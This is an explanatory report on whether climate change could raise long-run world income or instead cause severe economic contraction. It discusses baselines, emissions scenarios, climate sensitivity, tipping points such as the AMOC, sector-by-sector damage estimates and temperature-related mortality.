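# Whether climate change could make the world richer in the long run, and the risk of severe economic contraction

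## What the question compares, and who says what

Climate change affects the economy in many ways. Heat slows outdoor work, milder winters cut heating bills, shifts in rainfall help some harvests and ruin others, and rising seas threaten coasts. Economists usually combine these effects into a single percentage gain or loss in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services that a country or the world produces in a year. For a world that keeps its current policies and warms by 3°C by 2100, *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025) lists estimates ranging from a 2% loss to a 44% loss, and mentions other methods that give losses of up to 63%.

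Much of the disagreement is about evidence, but some of it arises because people compare different things. Some compare the future with today, and others compare it with a future without warming. They also differ in whether they consider the average person or the poorest, and the likely outcome or the worst one.

### Two claims that can both hold

The economist David Friedman, in *Consequences of Climate Change*, argues that warming might make people worse off in the short run but that "in the long run it will make us better off". He adds "Probably", and concedes in a footnote that the world is complicated and he may have missed something. The short run here means decades and the long run means centuries. The claim covers moderate warming over the next two or three centuries, not the next millennium or two, when burning all known fossil fuel might heat the planet by almost 12°C. Friedman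 bases it on general reasons, chiefly that people adapt and that cold places warm most, rather than on a calculated total. His earlier position, in *Externalities, Population and Climate* (2023), was that the gains and losses were too uncertain to tell whether their sum was positive or negative.

The warnings come from two groups. The first consists of actuaries, specialists in insurance and pension risk, at Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), who worked with climate scientists at the University of Exeter on *Planetary Solvency* (2025). *Planetary Solvency* says that mass mortality, mass migration, severe economic contraction and conflict become "more likely" if climate change and the loss of nature go unchecked, and gives a figure of 50% of GDP lost between 2070 and 2090. Its one-page summary makes the stronger claim that these outcomes are "likely". The second group studies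 global catastrophes. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that scientists have neglected the "low-probability, high-impact" end of the range. They measure catastrophe in deaths rather than economic output, defining a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

A probable gain over centuries is compatible with a small chance of disaster within one century. *The Effects of Climate Change on GDP in the 21st Century* (Shirley and Swanson, 2025), published by the US Congressional Budget Office, combines studies of how temperature affects American output with temperature forecasts to produce a single probability distribution for the effect on US GDP in 2100. On average, warming after 2024 lowers GDP by 4%, with a 5% chance that it lowers GDP by 21% or more and a 5% chance that it raises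 GDP by 6% or more. This does not support Friedman, since the average is a loss and the forecast stops at 2100. But someone who accepts the distribution can consistently say that the effect will probably be modest and that it could be very bad.

The reconciliation works better for Kemp and colleagues than for the actuaries. Kemp and colleagues attach no probability to catastrophe and think nobody can do so objectively. The actuaries, Trust and colleagues, rate economic losses of at least 10% or at least 25% by 2050 as "Possible", which on their scale means a 40–60% chance. That is too likely to be a remote risk, so they disagree outright with anyone who expects only modest losses over the next few decades. Friedman's claim about later centuries could still be true even if the actuaries are right.

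Some readers have also wrongly credited the actuaries with projecting a death toll of billions. Their table of severity levels lists "3°C or more by 2050" and "more than 4 billion deaths" in the same row. The IFoA now explains on its *Planetary Solvency* web page that the two entries share only a label, and that the report does not project that many deaths.

### Output, wealth and welfare

"Richer" can refer to output, wealth or welfare. Output is what people produce in a year, and output per person is roughly average income. Wealth is the stock of valuable things at one moment, such as houses, machines, farmland, ports and aquifers. Welfare is how well people's lives go.

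Wealth can fall without output falling. In a 2024 article on the economics site Econlib, David Henderson gives a friend's example from Florida, where seawater might seep into the fresh water and force people to pay for desalination. The spoiled aquifer is a loss of wealth, but GDP does not subtract that loss and counts the desalinated water as production. If a town that produces 100 each year must now spend 5 of it on water that used to be free, its measured output may still be 100, while its people have 95 left for everything else.

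Deaths are the largest omission. Henderson quotes Charles Kenny of the Center for Global Development on the American bombing of North Vietnam, which killed at least tens of thousands of people and destroyed more than half of the bridges. Two economists found no robust evidence of lasting damage to consumption, poverty or literacy by 2002. Kenny argues that a disaster can be severe even if its effect on long-run GDP is small. Henderson replies that the comparison is biased, because bombs do only harm and warming also brings benefits. That objection to the analogy is fair, but Kenny's point about measurement still holds. Output per person can even rise when people die. If the poorest tenth of humanity produced 1% of world output and all died, output per person would rise by 10%.

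GDP also omits wild species, clean air and anything else without a price, and an average doesn't show who gets what. The economist Cochrane (2021) grants most of these omissions but notes that health, long life and clean water are more common where GDP is higher, because only productive societies can afford them. This pattern generally holds across countries and centuries, but it is a weaker guide to climate damage, which can kill people or destroy a reef with little change in GDP. Wealth, as usually measured, also omits lives, unpriced nature and distribution. Welfare in principle leaves nothing out, but it has no agreed unit, so anyone who adds it up has to decide what a life is worth and how much more a dollar matters to a poor person than to a rich one.

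### Losses against a baseline

Nearly every published estimate compares a warmer future with a baseline, the path the economy would follow without further warming. If output is 100 today, the baseline for some future year is 200, and warming lowers that year's output to 180, the loss is 10%, even though output is higher than today.

The estimated effect of climate change depends on the baseline. Shirley and Swanson hold temperatures at their 2024 level, so they count only the effects of later warming. A comparison with the pre-industrial climate would also include the effects of warming that has already happened. In their 2023 report *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, the IFoA's actuaries objected to baselines with no warming and no energy transition because no such future is plausible. This is true, but such a baseline can still be used for comparison, as long as its growth is not treated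 as guaranteed.

It is easy to confuse a loss relative to a world without climate change with a fall from today's income. Friedman cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus of a 2.5% loss of output by the end of the century, in a model where consumption per person roughly triples. Income then ends at about 2.93 times today's level instead of 3 times. Friedman calls these increases of 300% and 292.5%, but those figures are future income as a percentage of today's, and the increases are 200% and 192.5%. The mistake is harmless here, but with larger losses, similar imprecision can make slower growth look like a collapse or hide a real one.

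In a severe contraction, world output per person falls to at least a quarter below its earlier peak and stays there for at least ten years. No recent downturn has been nearly this severe. According to Kenny, total world GDP fell by about 1.3% between 2008 and 2009, during the financial crisis, and by about 3.3% in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Economists use a damage function, a formula that converts an amount of warming into a loss or gain in income. A simple invented one might set the loss at 1% of output times the square of the warming in degrees Celsius, which gives 4% at 2°C and 9% at 3°C. The long-run effect depends on whether warming damages the level of output or its growth rate. Suppose income per person would grow by 2% a year without the damage. A level effect of 10% leaves income 10% below that baseline after both 25 and 75 years. A growth effect that cuts the rate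 from 2% to 1.5% is smaller at first but compounds, leaving income about 12% below the baseline after 25 years and 31% below it after 75.

### How large a loss would make people poorer than today

At 2% annual growth, income per person after 75 years is about 4.4 times today's. If income would grow to M times today's level without the extra warming, and warming reduces this by a fraction L, income ends up at M × (1 − L) times today's level. People are then poorer than today only if L exceeds 1 − 1/M, which is about 77% when M is 4.4. Slower growth lowers this threshold quickly.

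| Annual growth without further warming | Income per person after 75 years (today = 1) | Relative loss beyond which people are poorer than today | Income after a 50% relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.4 | 77% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 53% | 1.05 |
| 0.5% | 1.45 | 31% | 0.73 |
| 0% | 1 | any loss | 0.5 |

So a 50% relative loss is compatible with people having more than twice today's income, but it would still be enormous. If average annual income today is 100, 2% growth brings it to about 440 in year 75, and warming removes about 220 of that. The loss is more than twice what the average person now earns in a year. People would have in year 75 the income they could have had in year 40, and growth over the whole period would have averaged about 1.1% a year instead of 2%.

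Whether the loss is also a contraction depends on how fast it happens. If the 50% gap opens evenly over 75 years, income still rises every year. If it opens over ten years, income falls to about 61% of its peak. If growth then returned to 2%, income would reach about three quarters of its peak after another ten years and regain the peak after 25. Despite this difference, the IFoA web page uses both "50% loss in GDP" and "50% GDP contraction" for the same figure.

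The actuaries Trust and colleagues object more fundamentally that standard assessments show growth continuing even in a "hothouse world" simply because the modellers assumed more growth than damage. They are right that this kind of calculation cannot prove that growth will continue. It only converts an assumed growth rate and an assumed loss into an income, and war or famine could sharply lower the growth rate itself.

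As their own alternative, Trust, Bettis and colleagues (2026) use *Parasol Lost* to plot the share of GDP lost at each temperature. They conclude that somewhere between 1.5°C and 2°C the damage overwhelms world growth of 3% a year and could force "a structural decline in GDP and welfare". This compares the share of GDP lost with a yearly growth rate. If the curve shows a level effect, a 3% loss cancels about one year's growth, once. To stop growth altogether, the loss would have to deepen by about 3% of output every year, or warming would have to reduce the growth rate directly. The 3% is also growth in total output, part of which comes from a rising population, so a smaller loss would be enough to stop growth per person.

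### What the average hides

The outcomes in the table's lower rows could happen in particular countries, because some poor economies barely grow for decades. Consider a hypothetical world of two countries with equal populations. Income per person is $30,000 in the rich country and grows by 2% a year; in the poor country it is $2,000 and grows by 0.25%. Without further warming, they would reach about $132,500 and $2,400 after 75 years. If warming reduced income by 5% in the rich country and 40% in the poor one, they would instead reach about $125,900 and $1,450.

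In this example, half of humanity ends up 28% poorer than at the start, even though world income per person is about four times today's and the relative loss is under 6%. Those two world figures alone would suggest that warming had done little harm. A gain to the rich country could just as easily outweigh the poorer half's loss in the world total, so a higher average income is not evidence that most people are better off.

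Any verdict on the two claims depends on how much warming to expect and which abrupt changes might come with it. Economists estimate the gains and losses either by adding them up sector by sector or by inferring them from past temperatures and output. Whether the balance could turn positive over centuries depends partly on how those gains and losses divide among countries and how far adaptation reduces the harm. Hunger, war and forced migration need separate examination because they are the most likely ways for a gradual loss to become a sudden one. An estimate of the chance of a severe contraction has to take all of this into account.

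## How much warming and which abrupt changes to assume

Any estimate of the economic effects of climate change starts from an assumed amount of warming by some date. That amount depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, how much of it stays in the air and how strongly the climate responds. The same damage function can give very different results for 2.5°C of warming and for 5°C.

### From emissions to temperature

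In 2025 people emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2), according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). About 40 billion tonnes of this was CO2. The rest was mostly methane and nitrous oxide, which UNEP converts into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming.

Oceans, plants and soils absorb about half of the CO2 that people emit. The other half stays in the air and raises the concentration by about 2.5 parts per million each year. The concentration was about 280 parts per million before industrialisation and is now above 420. Because the gas accumulates, the concentration keeps rising even when emissions are steady.

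CO2 slows the escape of heat to space, so the planet warms until it loses as much heat as it receives. Warming rises almost in proportion to the total CO2 people have emitted. UNEP's rule of thumb is that five more years of emissions at the current rate add about 200 billion tonnes of CO2 and 0.1°C of warming.

That rule allows a rough check on more elaborate projections. Long-term warming is now about 1.4°C above the pre-industrial level, according to a UNEP study covered by Carrier Management (2026). If people emitted 40 billion tonnes of CO2 every year until 2100, the total of about 3,000 billion tonnes would add 1.5°C, bringing warming to 2.9°C. To reach 4°C by then, they would have to emit about 70 billion tonnes a year on average.

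The planet is warming a little faster than it would from CO2 alone, because methane adds to the warming and cleaner air contains fewer particles that reflect sunlight. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (Forster et al., 2025) estimates that human activity warmed the planet by 0.27°C per decade between 2015 and 2024. The World Meteorological Organization estimates a 75% chance that average warming over 2026–2030 will exceed 1.5°C, according to the Climate Centre.

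### Where current policies lead

Two organisations regularly project warming from governments' current policies and from their pledges. One is UNEP. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) and Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the UNEP report, both report its latest figures. The other is the research group that published Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

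| What governments do | UNEP, warming by 2100 | Climate Action Tracker, warming by 2100 (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C (2.2–3.4°C) |
| Meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | 2.6°C (2.1–3.2°C) |
| Also meet binding long-term targets | – | 2.1°C (1.7–2.6°C) |
| Meet every announced target, including net zero | 2.1°C | 1.9°C (1.5–2.4°C) |

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because UNEP draws partly on Climate Action Tracker's data. UNEP's headline number is also normally the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, while Climate Action Tracker gives the median, which warming is equally likely to end above or below. This difference may be why the UNEP study in Carrier Management puts warming under current policies at roughly 2.6°C rather than 2.8°C.

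Projections of warming under current policies have stopped falling. UNEP's fell from 3.1°C in its 2024 report to 2.8°C in the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) and stayed there in 2026. Climate Action Tracker's rose from 2.6°C to 2.7°C, mostly because of updated data. A little under 3°C by 2100 is therefore a reasonable central assumption, though about 2°C is possible if governments keep their promises.

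### Which emissions scenario to use

Climate modellers work with scenarios, which are possible paths of emissions with no probabilities attached. For more than a decade the most prominent high scenario was RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts of extra heat per square metre that greenhouse gases would trap in 2100. Its designers assumed a population of about 12 billion, slow technical progress and no climate policy. *Fool Us Once* (Pielke, 2026) quotes David Wallace-Wells and Zeke Hausfather, who wrote in an op-ed that coal use in the scenario would roughly quintuple by 2100. A later version, SSP5-8.5, assumed rapid growth fuelled by coal, oil and gas. Annual CO2 emissions pass 100 billion tonnes in both scenarios.

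Modellers had a good reason to run such a scenario, because a large change is easier to distinguish from natural variation in the weather. But researchers and journalists described it as "business as usual", which presented an extreme case as the expected one.

Emissions have not followed that path. UNEP finds that they grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by only 0.8% a year since 2016. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) dropped SSP5-8.5 from the new scenarios they designed for the next round of coordinated climate modelling. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, quote them as calling the scenario's emissions "implausible", partly because of the falling cost of renewable energy.

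*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) gives central estimates of 1.6°C to 3.3°C of warming in 2100 for the seven new scenarios, whereas the highest scenarios in the three previous rounds all reached about 4.6–4.9°C. The new "high" scenario has about half the total CO2 emissions of its predecessor. The "medium" scenario resembles current policies and reaches 2°C around 2050, 2.9°C in 2100 and 3°C around 2110.

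The new scenarios also assume that income per person in 2100 will be 10% to 25% lower than in the old ones. This revision is unrelated to climate damage but as large as many estimates of such damage, so an economist who compares the old income path with a new one could easily mistake it for an effect of warming.

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, pointing out that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the scenario's. Hausfather and Peters replied that high emissions from land use had hidden a growing gap between actual fossil-fuel emissions and those in the scenario. Schwalm and colleagues also argued that thawing soils and burning forests release carbon that the models leave out, so lower human emissions might still lead to RCP8.5's concentrations.

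The argument about missing carbon is sound, but the amounts are too small to justify the scenario. By UNEP's rule of thumb, raising warming in 2100 from 2.9°C to 4.7°C would take an extra 3,600 billion tonnes of CO2, or 90 years of emissions at the present rate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, estimated in 2021 that thawing permafrost would release about 66 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2100 for each degree of warming. Feedbacks of that size add tenths of a degree at most. Van Vuuren and colleagues nevertheless want most of the new simulations to start from emissions rather than concentrations, so that each model calculates how much carbon stays in the air.

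A better reason to study high warming is that warming doesn't stop in 2100. Hausfather reports a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150 in the medium scenario. For a claim about the next few centuries, such as Friedman's, the date when people stop adding CO2 matters more than the temperature in 2100.

### Climate sensitivity

Even if everyone agreed on future emissions, the amount of warming would be uncertain because climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2, isn't known precisely. In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5–4°C (at least a 66% chance) and a very likely range of 2–5°C (at least a 90% chance). The very likely range extends 2°C above the best estimate but only 1°C below it.

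The asymmetry comes from feedbacks. If nothing else changed, a doubling of CO2 would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds change as well. If these feedbacks return a fraction f of any warming as further warming, the total is 1.2 + 1.2f + 1.2f² and so on, which adds up to

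warming = 1.2°C / (1 − f).

If f is 0.6, the warming is 3°C. Lowering f by 0.1 reduces the warming by 0.6°C, to 2.4°C, while raising f by 0.1 increases it by 1°C, to 4°C. So even if scientists are equally likely to have set f too high or too low, warming could exceed their estimate by more than it could fall short. Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker make this argument in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (2007).

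The warming so far also makes a very low climate sensitivity implausible, but a high one is harder to rule out because pollution particles have hidden an uncertain amount of warming and the oceans have delayed some. Evidence from past ice ages and warm periods reduces this uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it. James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 for a sensitivity of about 4.5°C, higher than most climate scientists accept.

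### The chance of passing 4°C by 2100

Estimating the chance of a given temperature requires combining the uncertainty about emissions with the uncertainty about climate sensitivity. Warming in 2100 grows less than proportionally with sensitivity, because the oceans take longer to warm fully when sensitivity is high. For a rough calculation, it can be taken to grow with the square root of sensitivity. For an intermediate emissions scenario, the IPCC's 2021 report put late-century warming at 2.7°C, with 3.5°C as the upper end of the very likely range, a ratio of 1.3. The corresponding figures for sensitivity are 3°C and 5°C, a ratio of 1.67, and the square root of that is 1.29.

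In the medium scenario, warming of 4°C is 1.38 times the central estimate of 2.9°C. To reach 4°C, climate sensitivity would have to be 5.7°C, which is 1.38², or 1.9, times its central value of 3°C. The IPCC's range leaves about a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 5°C, so the chance of one above 5.7°C is perhaps 2%. The table repeats this calculation for two other scenarios. The probabilities of the scenarios are invented for the example.

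| Emissions path | Assumed probability | Central warming in 2100 | Sensitivity needed for 4°C | Chance of passing 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments meet long-term targets | 30% | 2.1°C | 10.9°C | close to 0% |
| Medium scenario | 55% | 2.9°C | 5.7°C | 2% |
| High scenario | 15% | 3.3°C | 4.4°C | 10% |

Weighting each chance by the probability of its path gives 0.55 × 2% + 0.15 × 10%, or about 3%. This is probably too low, because it leaves out uncertainty about how much carbon the land and oceans will absorb. If we widen the spread of temperatures by 30% to allow for that, the total doubles to about 6%.

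The choice of scenarios matters more than either refinement. A scenario like RCP8.5, with central warming of 4.7°C, has about a 90% chance of passing 4°C. Moving 10 percentage points of probability to it from the medium scenario raises the overall chance of passing 4°C from 3% to about 11%.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. worries that this remaining tail will bring RCP8.5 back under another name. He objects to the op-ed by Wallace-Wells and Hausfather describing the new scenarios as "forecasts", which he says they are not. *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (Pielke 2026) begins its case against the plausibility of high emissions with the carbon content of energy, which has been falling since 1900, long before any climate policy. Pielke also notes that the modellers intend the high scenario to be exploratory rather than a reference case.

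Pielke is right that nobody should present the high scenario, let alone its upper tail, as the expected future. But warming of 4°C no longer depends on a fivefold increase in coal use. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the IAMC, a consortium of scenario modellers, notes that warming under the new high scenario could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because the climate's response is uncertain. An analysis of worst cases should include 4°C, with a probability of a few per cent.

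### Tipping points

The temperatures above describe a climate that changes fairly smoothly. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes by its own dynamics, and the change is hard to reverse. Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, reviewed the evidence on where these thresholds lie and how long each change would take.

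| System | Threshold, best estimate (range) | Duration, best estimate (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3°C) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3°C) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
| Abrupt permafrost thaw | 1.5°C (1–2.3°C) | 200 years (100–300) |
| Amazon dieback | 3.5°C (2–6°C) | 100 years (50–200) |
| AMOC collapse | 4°C (1.4–8°C) | 50 years (15–300) |

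The systems with the lowest thresholds mostly change slowly. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (Möller et al., 2024) estimates the tipping risk for the two ice sheets, the AMOC and the Amazon. If current policies continue for the rest of this century, it puts the risk that at least one of the four tips by 2300 at 45%, with a range from 23% to 71%, even if temperatures later return below 1.5°C. That is a serious risk, but much of it concerns ice that would take many centuries to melt, so the 45% is not the chance of an abrupt economic shock before 2100.

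#### The Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north. In the North Atlantic the water cools, becomes denser and sinks, which helps draw more water north. Rain and melting ice dilute the salt and make the water lighter, so less of it sinks. The weaker current then brings less salt from the south, which weakens it further. Past some threshold, this feedback could shut down the northern part of the circulation. Northern Europe would then cool sharply and tropical rain belts would shift, affecting harvests in both regions.

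Scientists broadly agree that the AMOC will weaken this century but disagree about whether it will collapse. In 2021 the IPCC had "medium confidence" that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen's *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) predicted a collapse around the middle of the century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. The paper used sea surface temperatures as a stand-in for the current's strength and looked for fluctuations that grow larger and slower, as they do when a system nears a threshold.

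Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues tested that method in 2024 with other temperature records and assumptions. Their predicted dates ranged from 2050 to beyond the year 8000. That range is too wide for the method to date a collapse, but it doesn't show that a collapse is far off.

Climate model results also differ. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, subjected 34 models to extreme greenhouse gas levels and large inflows of fresh water. In every model, winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface, which sustained a weakened circulation. Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) examined simulations that continue past 2100 and found that the sinking of water in the far north eventually shut down in every model under high emissions and in some under intermediate or low emissions.

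These findings conflict less than the headlines about them, because the two groups define collapse differently. A current that survives by Baker's definition may still be too weak to carry the heat that keeps Europe's climate as it is. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that the AMOC will collapse. The IPCC's judgement and the slow pace of the modelled shutdowns are consistent with a chance of perhaps a few per cent, and at most about one in ten, that it collapses before 2100. There is a higher chance that this century's emissions make a later collapse unavoidable.

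#### Ice, permafrost and forest

As the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which speeds up the melting. Much of the West Antarctic sheet rests on ground below sea level that slopes downwards inland. As its edge retreats, it moves into deeper water where the ice is thicker, so the ice flows out faster. Losing all of Greenland's ice would raise sea level by about 7 metres, and losing all of West Antarctica's would raise it by about 3 metres.

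The IPCC's central estimate is that sea level will rise a little over half a metre this century with intermediate emissions. It could not rule out almost 2 metres under very high emissions, but that figure relies partly on a disputed idea that tall ice cliffs would collapse under their own weight. The scenarios don't include a sudden worldwide flood, so coastal economies face a long retreat from the shore or rising costs for sea defences.

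Permafrost is ground that stays frozen all year. When it thaws, microbes break down old plant matter and release CO2 and methane. The IPCC's estimate points to a gradual release, though some writers describe permafrost as a "bomb". Warming from 1.4°C to 2.9°C would release about 100 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2100, enough to add 0.05°C by UNEP's rule of thumb. The top of the IPCC's range would add about 0.1°C, before counting methane. The ground can collapse abruptly in places and wreck roads and pipelines, but there is little evidence of a single threshold for all permafrost.

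The Amazon forest produces much of its own rain. Trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, and the wind carries it to trees further inland. When drought, fire or logging destroys trees, the forest downwind receives less rain. The threshold of 3.5°C applies to warming alone, and deforestation lowers it. Climate Action Tracker calls 1.5°C combined with deforestation "already a threshold for widespread loss". Bernardo Flores and colleagues estimated in 2024 that by 2050 between 10% and 47% of the forest will face combined stresses that could push it into a different state, though not all of the exposed forest would die. Much of the danger comes from clearing, which governments can reduce directly. Deforestation in Brazil's Amazon fell by 31% in 2024.

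Of these systems, the AMOC is the most likely to cause a large, rapid shock to the world economy within a century, because it could change in only decades and the change would affect several continents. This report considers what such a shock might cost as part of its estimate of severe contraction.

### Damage figures without a scenario

A headline about climate damage means little unless it states the warming it assumes. The invented damage function from earlier illustrates this, because it sets the loss at 1% of output times the square of the warming in °C. The 1.4°C of warming that has already happened gives a loss of about 2%, and subtracting that from each result leaves the effect of further warming.

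| Assumed warming in 2100 | Loss from further warming |
|---|---|
| 2.1°C (governments meet long-term targets) | about 2.5% |
| 2.9°C (medium scenario) | about 6.5% |
| 4.7°C (SSP5-8.5) | about 20% |

The same formula gives a loss of a fifth of world output or of about 6%, depending on how much warming is assumed. The lower figure is for a little under 3°C, which is where the world is heading. Someone who sees only the higher figure and applies it to that temperature will take the loss to be three times what the formula gives.

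Omitting the emissions scenario matters less for dates close to the present. Global Tipping Points' *Planetary Solvency Dashboard*, an online companion to the actuaries' report, lists a "19% GDP impact by 2050" without naming a scenario. The number matches an estimate that Maximilian Kotz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024 and have since retracted. They had found that losses would be much the same under high and low emissions until mid-century and would differ greatly only after that. A missing scenario would therefore be a serious fault in a figure for 2100, but it is not the main weakness of the 19% figure.

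The dashboard's assumptions about temperature are harder to defend. The actuaries rate warming of 3°C or more by 2050 as "Possible", the same 40–60% chance they give to losing at least a quarter of GDP by then. To get there from 1.4°C in 24 years, the planet would have to warm by almost 0.7°C per decade, about two and a half times the recent rate. Even for SSP5-8.5, which modellers have now dropped, the IPCC put 3°C at the top of its very likely range for the middle of the century. The actuaries' rating for GDP losses would therefore need to rest on damage at around 2°C rather than 3°C.

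## Adding up gains and losses sector by sector

To calculate a bottom-up total, economists estimate the physical effects of warming, such as extra deaths from heat, land lost to the sea or fuel saved in winter. They then put a price on each effect and add up the results. It is easy to see where the total comes from, but it covers only the effects that someone has measured and priced.

*A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (Tol, 2024) points out that simple addition ignores price changes and links between sectors, such as the effect of water shortages on farming. Many newer studies therefore feed the physical effects into a model of all the markets in an economy. If heat cuts harvests in such a model, food prices rise and farmers use more fertiliser and labour, which offsets part of the loss. But these models rely on national accounts, so most leave out deaths and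 damage to nature.

The choice of prices can decide whether the total is a gain or a loss. Economists usually price deaths based on what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the "value of a statistical life" is $5 million. Poorer people can afford to pay less, so many studies give their lives a lower price. Suppose that warming causes 100 extra deaths in a poor country, priced at $400,000 each, and prevents 10 deaths in a rich country, priced at $8 million each. The total is a gain of $40 million, although 90 more people die.

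### The main gains and losses

Tol found nine studies that break their totals down by sector. Where a study left out a sector, he used the average from the studies that included it. The table gives the resulting averages for 2.5°C of warming, with some of the smaller items combined.

| Effect | Average gain or loss (% of world income) |
|---|---|
| Other markets, mainly lower labour productivity in the heat | −0.64 |
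| Health | −0.48 |
| Less pleasant climate | −0.33 |
| Coasts (sea defences, lost dry land and wetland) | −0.27 |
| Farming and forestry | −0.24 |
| Extreme weather and catastrophes | −0.21 |
| Ecosystems | −0.20 |
| Settlements | −0.17 |
| Energy (cooling costs minus heating savings) | −0.12 |
| Water | −0.10 |
| Tourism, air pollution and migration | −0.23 |
| Time use, mainly outdoor leisure | +0.29 |
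| **Total** | **−2.71** |

The studies subtract the best-known gains from losses in the same sector, so these gains don't have separate rows. Lower heating bills are counted under energy, fewer deaths from cold under health, and CO2 fertilisation, the boost that extra carbon dioxide gives plants, under farming.

The largest loss, from lower labour productivity, is based on little evidence. Only two of the nine studies seem to have estimated it themselves, at 0.3% and 1% of income, and the average is filled in for the other seven. Tol notes that many market models take this effect from a single 2009 study and hold air conditioning constant. Holding it constant probably overstates the loss for offices and factories, though air conditioning does little for farm and construction workers.

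*Energy*, a more recent paper from the research group Climate Impact Lab, projects that warming will raise electricity use by 6% on average by 2050, partly because higher incomes will let more people afford cooling. It also projects that heating fuel use will fall by 1.6 gigajoules per person per year in today's high-income countries and by 0.2 gigajoules in low-income countries. At current gas prices, the larger reduction would save a European only about €53 a year.

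More than half of the coastal loss comes from wetlands, which rarely have a market price. Sea defences and lost dry land together come to only 0.1% of income. The estimates behind the figure for extreme weather differ sharply. One study put the loss at 1.02%, and the four others that covered it put it at 0.01% or less.

Estimates for health range from 0.01% to 1.21% of income. They include infectious diseases, but Tol notes in *A Scorecard for Humanity* that researchers agree climate change is not the main driver of the spread of malaria. The recent debate about health is mostly about deaths from heat and cold.

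### Deaths from heat and cold

Cold currently kills far more people than heat. *Are there more cold deaths than heat deaths?* (Alahmad, Tobias and colleagues, 2025) cites a global estimate of about 4.6 million deaths a year from cold and 489,000 from heat. SEforALL's *Global heat mortality data* gives similar counts of heat deaths, at 539,000 and 546,000 a year. In decades of data from 30 countries, Marshall Burke and colleagues found that cold killed more people than heat in every setting they considered (reported in Marginal Revolution's *Understanding and Addressing Temperature Impacts on Mortality*, 2025).

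Whether warming saves lives depends on the shape of the curve that links temperature to the risk of death. The curve is roughly U-shaped, with the lowest risk at a comfortable temperature. Alahmad and colleagues illustrate it with deaths from heart and circulatory disease in Barcelona between 2000 and 2018. The risk was lowest on days that averaged 23.6°C. It was 1.5 times as high on the coldest day, which averaged 1.4°C, and 2.4 times as high on the hottest, which averaged 32.1°C. Cold still accounted for 10,772 deaths and heat for only 556, because most days were below 23.6°C, including many mild ones.

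Between the optimum and the two extremes, the risk of death rises by an average of about 16 percentage points for each degree above the optimum and about 2 points for each degree below it. If both sides of the U were straight lines, an extra degree of warming would cause more deaths than it prevented once about one day in eight was hotter than the optimum. The number of people who die from cold today is therefore a poor guide to how many lives further warming will save.

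Warming may have saved lives on balance so far. In Our World in Data's *How many people die from extreme temperatures* (2024), Hannah Ritchie describes a study of 2000 to 2019 in which heat deaths rose but cold deaths fell by more, so temperature-related deaths fell by about 650,000 a year. Ritchie cautions that better health care and higher incomes may explain part of that fall.

#### The estimate of 850,000 fewer deaths

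In 2006, Francesco Bosello, Roberto Roson and Richard Tol estimated that a further 1.03°C of warming would prevent a net 850,000 deaths in 2050. They expected 1.76 million fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease and 910,000 more from malaria, diarrhoeal diseases and respiratory illness.

Frank Ackerman and Elizabeth Stanton disputed this in a reply, republished as *Can Climate Change Save Lives?* (2017). They objected that the estimate relied on a simple relationship between temperature and mortality and ignored how people adapt to gradual changes in average temperature. It also left out extreme weather and extended the effects of small temperature changes far beyond the range its main sources seemed to support.

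People who adapt to a warmer climate cope better with heat but worse with cold, so milder winters save fewer lives than today's curve implies. The whole net gain came from fewer cardiovascular deaths, so a moderate error in that estimate could have removed it. If warming prevented half as many of those deaths as Bosello and colleagues expected, there would be 30,000 more deaths overall instead of 850,000 fewer.

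#### A global estimate with adaptation

Carleton, Jina and colleagues (2020), in *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, measured this U-shaped curve from death records covering 40 countries and 38% of the world's population. They found that the curve is flatter where people are richer or more used to the temperature. For example, a hot day kills fewer people in Houston than in Seattle. They used these differences to predict the curve for 24,378 regions, including those without data, and to project how it would change as incomes rose and the climate warmed.

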